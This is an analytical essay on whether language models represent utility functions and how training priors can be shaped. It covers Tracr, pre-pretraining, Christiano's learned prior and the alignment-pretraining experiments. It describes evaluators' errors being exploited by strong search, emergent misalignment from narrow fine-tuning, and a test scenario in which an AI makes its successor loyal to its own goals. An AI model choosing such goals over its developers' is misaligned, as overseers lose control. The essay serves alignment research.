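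The mathematics fits language models easily because their last step is a softmax over a sum of contributions. But we can split that sum in endless ways and call each part an agent, which is a reason for caution. Log-probabilities are also odd utilities, because an agent that maximised their average would apologise every time, for a utility of −0.22, and would have no reason to give explanations 19 per cent of the time. Calling the distribution a preference therefore assumes the same random choice rule as McFadden's model.

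Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the idea that encouraging a kind persona in a model also creates a hostile counterpart. They prove that, within their framework, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more at first than only reinforcing the kind one. Researchers could use the theorem to guide experiments, but to find such agents in a real network they would need evidence about how it works internally, such as parts that they can strengthen or remove separately.

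### What architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning explain

Softmax guarantees that a model's choice probabilities on any single menu can be described by utilities, whatever its weights, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that these utilities agree between menus. A language model reads both options in one prompt and doesn't have to score them separately, so it can favour whichever option comes first, and it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The low rate of such cycles in large models must therefore come mostly from training.

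None of these experiments reports results for a model with random weights given the same questions. Random networks often compute constant functions, so an untrained model might give "A" the higher probability whatever the options are. It would then look indifferent between all 500 outcomes once its answers were averaged over both orders. This indifference corresponds to a constant utility function, which is technically coherent but expresses no preferences, like the zero reward in inverse reinforcement learning.

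Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the rankings come largely from pretraining data. More capable models have more similar utilities, even across developers, and these developers train on overlapping text. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because they didn't vary the data. Developers also fine-tune their assistants towards similar goals, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, which could make the rankings converge too. Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all 12 models they tested, and its source is similarly unclear. The models may have learned it from financial advice on the internet or from training that rewards caution. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these causes.

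The evidence about what fine-tuning can do is much better. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to follow their formula with a β of 0.0001 and another with a β of 0.0045. On menus not used in training, the fitted values were 0.000087 and 0.00456, which are very close to the targets but differ from them by several times the reported standard errors. Training took about an hour for one copy and two and a half for the other. Training also almost removed the bias between identical portfolios, because the loss penalised that bias directly. The more risk-averse copy still produced cycles in 5 of 120 triples.

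Mazeika and colleagues changed a broader set of preferences. They had language models play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open questions, it picked its highest-ranked option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before fine-tuning, so its open answers matched the new ranking slightly less often than they had matched the old one.

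Fine-tuning can also teach the procedure for using a utility function. Yamin and colleagues trained their models to keep their original probability, write out the calculation and choose the action with the lower expected cost. Three of the models then contradicted themselves in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions when the costs came in a familiar form. The skill carried over better to new subjects, such as from finance to medicine, than to new kinds of description. When training had left out a class of payoffs, such as bets and trades, three of the six models did worse than they had with written reasoning before fine-tuning. The procedure they had learned depended partly on how the costs were described, even when the correct decision was the same.

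## What the answer means for alignment, and how the prior can be changed

A system that compares expected utilities and one that applies a learned mapping need very different repairs, so it matters which kind training has produced. Suppose the depot installs a new chute and the sorter starts crushing parcels. If the sorter compares expected utilities, one of its numbers may be wrong, and a technician should look for it. If it applies a learned mapping, there may be no such number, and it is more likely that its training never included a chute like this one.

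### Correcting a represented utility function

A technician with the first kind of sorter has to find the utility function, work out which outcome each number stands for, and change the wrong numbers. Numbers that track value aren't necessarily the utility function. For example, correcting the value estimate in Leela's chess network need not change its moves, because the network doesn't choose moves by that estimate. A network may also contain several copies of a value, as the maze-solving mouse seems to contain several copies of the cheese's location, so a technician could correct one and miss the others. Fine-tuning a model's answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their citizens' assembly, doesn't show that anything inside the model now evaluates outcomes differently.

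An evaluator's rare errors matter more as the search gets stronger. Suppose an evaluator is right about every plan except one in 10,000, which it rates far too highly. A planner that compares 10 random plans will find such a plan about 0.1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10 per cent, and with 100,000 it is nearly certain. The planner will then choose the bad plan, because it has the highest score. An evaluator that passed every test with a weak planner can therefore fail with a strong one.

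A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes a version of this for language models. Developers can train a reward model to score answers, then either generate many answers and keep the best (direct optimisation) or train the language model to produce high-scoring answers at the first attempt (amortised optimisation). The commenter points to experiments in which over-optimisation followed a different mathematical curve for each method. But both methods rely on the same reward model, so amortising the search doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

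### Whether learned mappings are safer

Millidge thinks amortised systems are probably much safer than direct optimisers. If dangerous actions are very improbable in the training data, a network that matches the data more closely should be safer. The main risk is that the network gives such actions more probability than the data justify. He expects few sudden jumps in ability, because generative models improve less and less as data and computing power grow. He also thinks developers might be able to give an amortised system a general, fuzzy notion of human values, which he doubts they could do with a direct optimiser.

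The same reasoning implies a limit on what these systems can do. If someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves alignment, an ideal model of today's text would produce what people today might write under that title, because the real textbook isn't in the data.

One objection is that a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by exploring, and with enough computing power it could explore nearly everything, including the dangerous solutions that a direct optimiser would find. A commenter asked whether removing those solutions from the data would be any easier than keeping a search away from them. Another doubted that behaviour in unfamiliar situations is as predictable as Millidge suggests, since the known trends describe performance on familiar data and nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun agents support this doubt, since their play on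 familiar levels did not reveal that they would ignore a coin in a new place.

Another objection is commercial, and it seems hard to answer. People want AI systems to solve problems that nobody has solved, so they have a reason to add search wherever it helps. Millidge expects the difficulty of planning in an open-ended world to limit the use of search, but written reasoning has already made some planning much easier for language models.

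If a system relies on a mapping, designers can do most by adding training cases that distinguish the intended behaviour from its likely substitutes, as moving the coin in a few levels did in CoinRun. But they first have to think of the right cases.

### Which part decides in a new situation

Millidge thinks the most likely design is a hybrid that is mostly amortised, as he believes people are. People respond almost automatically when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy. If an AI system divides its work in this way, it will plan in the situations where its training data give the least guidance. The argument that amortised systems are safe will then not apply to many of the cases where safety is most in doubt.

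In AlphaGo, the mapping suggests moves and the search chooses among them. This may keep the search close to familiar behaviour, but the protection weakens when a plan has several levels. One commenter imagined a planner that uses a language model to generate possible strategies, picks one, then does the same for tactics and for individual steps. With 10 suggestions at each of the three levels, the planner makes only 30 evaluations but can reach 1,000 plans. Each suggestion might look ordinary even if the combination never appears in the training data.

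A researcher could test whether the mapping or the planner determines the system's choices by constructing new cases where the two favour different actions, then changing the planner's values. If the choices change to match, the planner determines them, and its utility function needs the most attention. If they don't, the researcher should look at what the mapping learned.

### Ray's library of functions

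All of these repairs start from a trained system. Ray's proposal in *Hacking the Transformer Prior* starts before training:

1. Write some useful functions, such as the induction head, in RASP or a similar language.
2. Set a small fraction of a new language model's weights so that they compute these functions, and draw the rest at random as usual.
3. Train the model and study how it learns to use the functions. Either freeze them or let training change them, and see what happens to them.
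4. Look for functions that the model developed by itself, write versions that people understand, and start again with a bigger library.

Ray hoped that repeating this loop would produce increasingly interpretable transformers, and perhaps eventually one made entirely of functions people wrote. Step 2 changes the prior directly, because an induction head is improbable in random weights but present in every network that starts with the library.

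The library contains functions that perform tasks. A designer could try to add a preference by writing a program for the last part of the depot sorter's decision, where it multiplies probabilities by utilities and compares the totals. But the program needs an input that means "this parcel will be late", and random weights contain no concept of lateness. Training would have to connect the right concept to that input, and it might instead connect something else that fits the training data equally well, such as the colour of the label.

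### Compiling programs into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made the first two steps practical for small programs. Its compiler builds a graph of the operations in a RASP program and works out which values each variable can take. It turns every operation on a single position into an ordinary layer and every select-and-aggregate pair into an attention head. Then it orders these parts so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and gives each variable its own dimensions in the network's internal list of numbers so that variables don't interfere with one another.

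This is wasteful, and Lindner and colleagues tried to compress the results. One compiled program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Gradient descent could compress it from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer worked in quite the same way. The original stored each token's target position by switching on one of several numbers, whereas the compressed version seemed to use the size of a single number. This happened even though training changed only the weights that did the compressing and rewarded the network for matching the original at each layer. A program could change much more in step 3 of Ray's plan, which has no such constraints.

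Later work moved from small compiled networks to real language models. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained GPT-2-large so that the variables of a compiled program could be read from its activations. They tested three programs, comparing each with ordinary fine-tuning on the same task. The bracket-checking program carried over well. On sequences three times as long as those in training, the model with the program was right 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for the ordinary one. The addition program did not carry over, and on four-digit sums the model with the program scored 0.9 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the ordinary one (some of the tests were beyond the compiled programs themselves). Vergara-Browne and Soto did not train the models further to see whether the programs survived.

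*Tracr* leaves out layer normalisation, whose rescaling would disrupt a compiled program's arithmetic. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes a way to cancel a similar rescaling in modern language models. Sah uses it to write arithmetic circuits into two models without any training, placing the circuits in new dimensions added alongside the old ones. Sah reports 99.2 and 100 per cent accuracy on six-digit arithmetic, compared with 42.2 and 61.7 per cent after fine-tuning on 12,800 examples. The paper is a preprint by one researcher, and the models with circuits were tested without any training after the circuits were added.

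*Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) is closer to Ray's picture of a programmer with a library. It attaches compiled functions to the last layer of a Llama model. The model learns which function to call and what inputs to use. For step 4, *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) tries to automate the reading by training a network to translate compiled weights back into RASP.

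A limited search found no experiment that carried out Ray's step 3 on a language model by writing functions into its starting weights by hand and then training it normally. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes a toy version. It trains a three-layer transformer in which two competing parts of induction circuits start with random strengths, then identifies the winning circuit by checking which one performs best alone. Training can adjust only seven quantities, so the experiment leaves out most of the ways a real network could overwrite a function.

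### Training on brackets and proofs first

Another way to change the starting weights is to train a network briefly on artificial sequences before it sees any language. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used formal languages such as correctly matched brackets. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of simple algorithms, such as lists with duplicates removed. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used steps of logical proofs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of sequence in models with up to 7 billion weights.

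| Experiment | First stage | Language training afterwards | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | formal languages | about 1.6 billion tokens | same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | simple algorithms | 655 million tokens | same loss with 45% fewer tokens |
| Cheng and colleagues | logical proofs | about 100 billion tokens | 80% accuracy on language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens |
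| Yamaguchi and colleagues | interleaved brackets | up to 100 billion tokens | at least 21 billion tokens |

The first stage seems to leave useful structure in the weights. Jiang and colleagues found that training on brackets raised a small transformer's accuracy at looking up an item in a list from about 10 to 98 per cent. The benefit vanished when they shuffled the symbols within the training sequences. Accuracy also fell sharply when they shuffled the weights within each layer of trained networks, which preserved the sizes of the weights but destroyed their arrangement. Some of the structure left by the first stage is harmful, though. After training on removing duplicates, a network scored 18.9 per cent on the lookup task when all its weights were transferred and 88.9 per cent when only its attention layers were.

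Some of this structure lasts. Hu and colleagues report that attention heads formed during the first stage remained crucial to the model's later performance on grammar tests. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a first stage that simulated a stack of items helped a model learn to answer questions at every point tested over billions of tokens of language training. The same stage gave no benefit when it came after the language training, so it works more like a change to the prior than like additional training.

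*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers several languages, reports that such training doesn't always help. Cheng and colleagues reported a final accuracy of 87.4 per cent on 17 tasks with the first stage and 77.3 per cent without it. But they kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first stage had reached 80 per cent, which favours those models. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw a gain of at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text, mostly from single runs. Training on ordinary text for the same number of steps made almost no difference. They found no consistent link between the gains and grammar. The kinds of sequence that helped also made models better at retrieving something from much earlier in a text, such as a list of nouns. The induction head did something similar with Ada's surname.

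These experiments measured skills, and a network that retrieves information better can use that skill for any goal. But the experiments do bring Ray's idea closer in one respect. A few lines of code can generate all this artificial data, so Jiang and colleagues suggest it may be possible to calculate suitable starting weights directly. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar suggestion, because turning a simple rule into millions of examples seems wasteful.

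### Christiano's better prior

Christiano wants to change the prior for a different reason: he worries that an agent with a simple goal could gain influence by supplying a better prior than the network's own. He proposes giving the system a good enough prior from the start that no such agent has an advantage. He accepts that a network can never use people's real prior exactly, and asks only that nothing the network learns should predictably do better than the prior it was given, as judged by people's considered beliefs.

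In his proposal "Learning the prior", people supply this prior by judging written background assumptions. Call a set of assumptions *z*. The system searches for the *z* with the highest value of

ln P(*z*) + Σ ln P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*),

where *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the training examples and their answers. People judge both how plausible *z* is and how well it predicts each answer.

In the depot, one *z* might be that the postcode determines the chute, and another that the border colour does. Both predict the training labels equally well, so the second term is the same for both. If people find the postcode rule 1,000 times as plausible, its score is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. People then use that rule to label new examples, including southern parcels with blue borders, and a network trains on their answers. The network no longer has to extend a rule from northern labels to unfamiliar ones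 by itself, when its own prior could lead it to the border rule.

A realistic *z* would be too long for anyone to judge without help from AI, and the search for it would probably use a neural network, which has its own prior. Christiano calls the approach plausible enough to pursue. His proposal includes no experiments to test whether the better prior would survive further training.

### Changing what models read about AI

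In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of pretraining data affects something closer to a model's aims. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

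The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designs its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own goals. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

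| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good result on the second set makes it unlikely that the last model had simply memorised answers. However, the two sets had the same format, and the same language model generated both from texts about AI safety.

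The effect of the aligned documents survived later training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on about 4 billion tokens of mostly ordinary conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The effect of the misaligned documents did not last, and after the later training the model given them chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did.

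The aligned documents also worked when they were added late. The rate after the later training was 15.2 per cent when they were added only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were present throughout. Training on stacks, by contrast, helped only if it came first. The aligned documents change the second prior, the one in the pretrained weights, and designers can make this change without altering the distribution of random weights.

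It is less clear that the documents changed what the models want. The questions measure how a model expects an AI assistant to act, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models don't work harder for outcomes they rank highly. A model could learn that AI assistants in stories choose the aligned option and still not value the result. But a model that plays an assistant might act on that expectation, so the change could matter even if no part of the network represents a utility function.

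Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misaligned much more broadly, and Tice and colleagues found that the aligned documents did not prevent this. They did not test reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. It would be a harder test, because it can strengthen any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that the documents had made rare.
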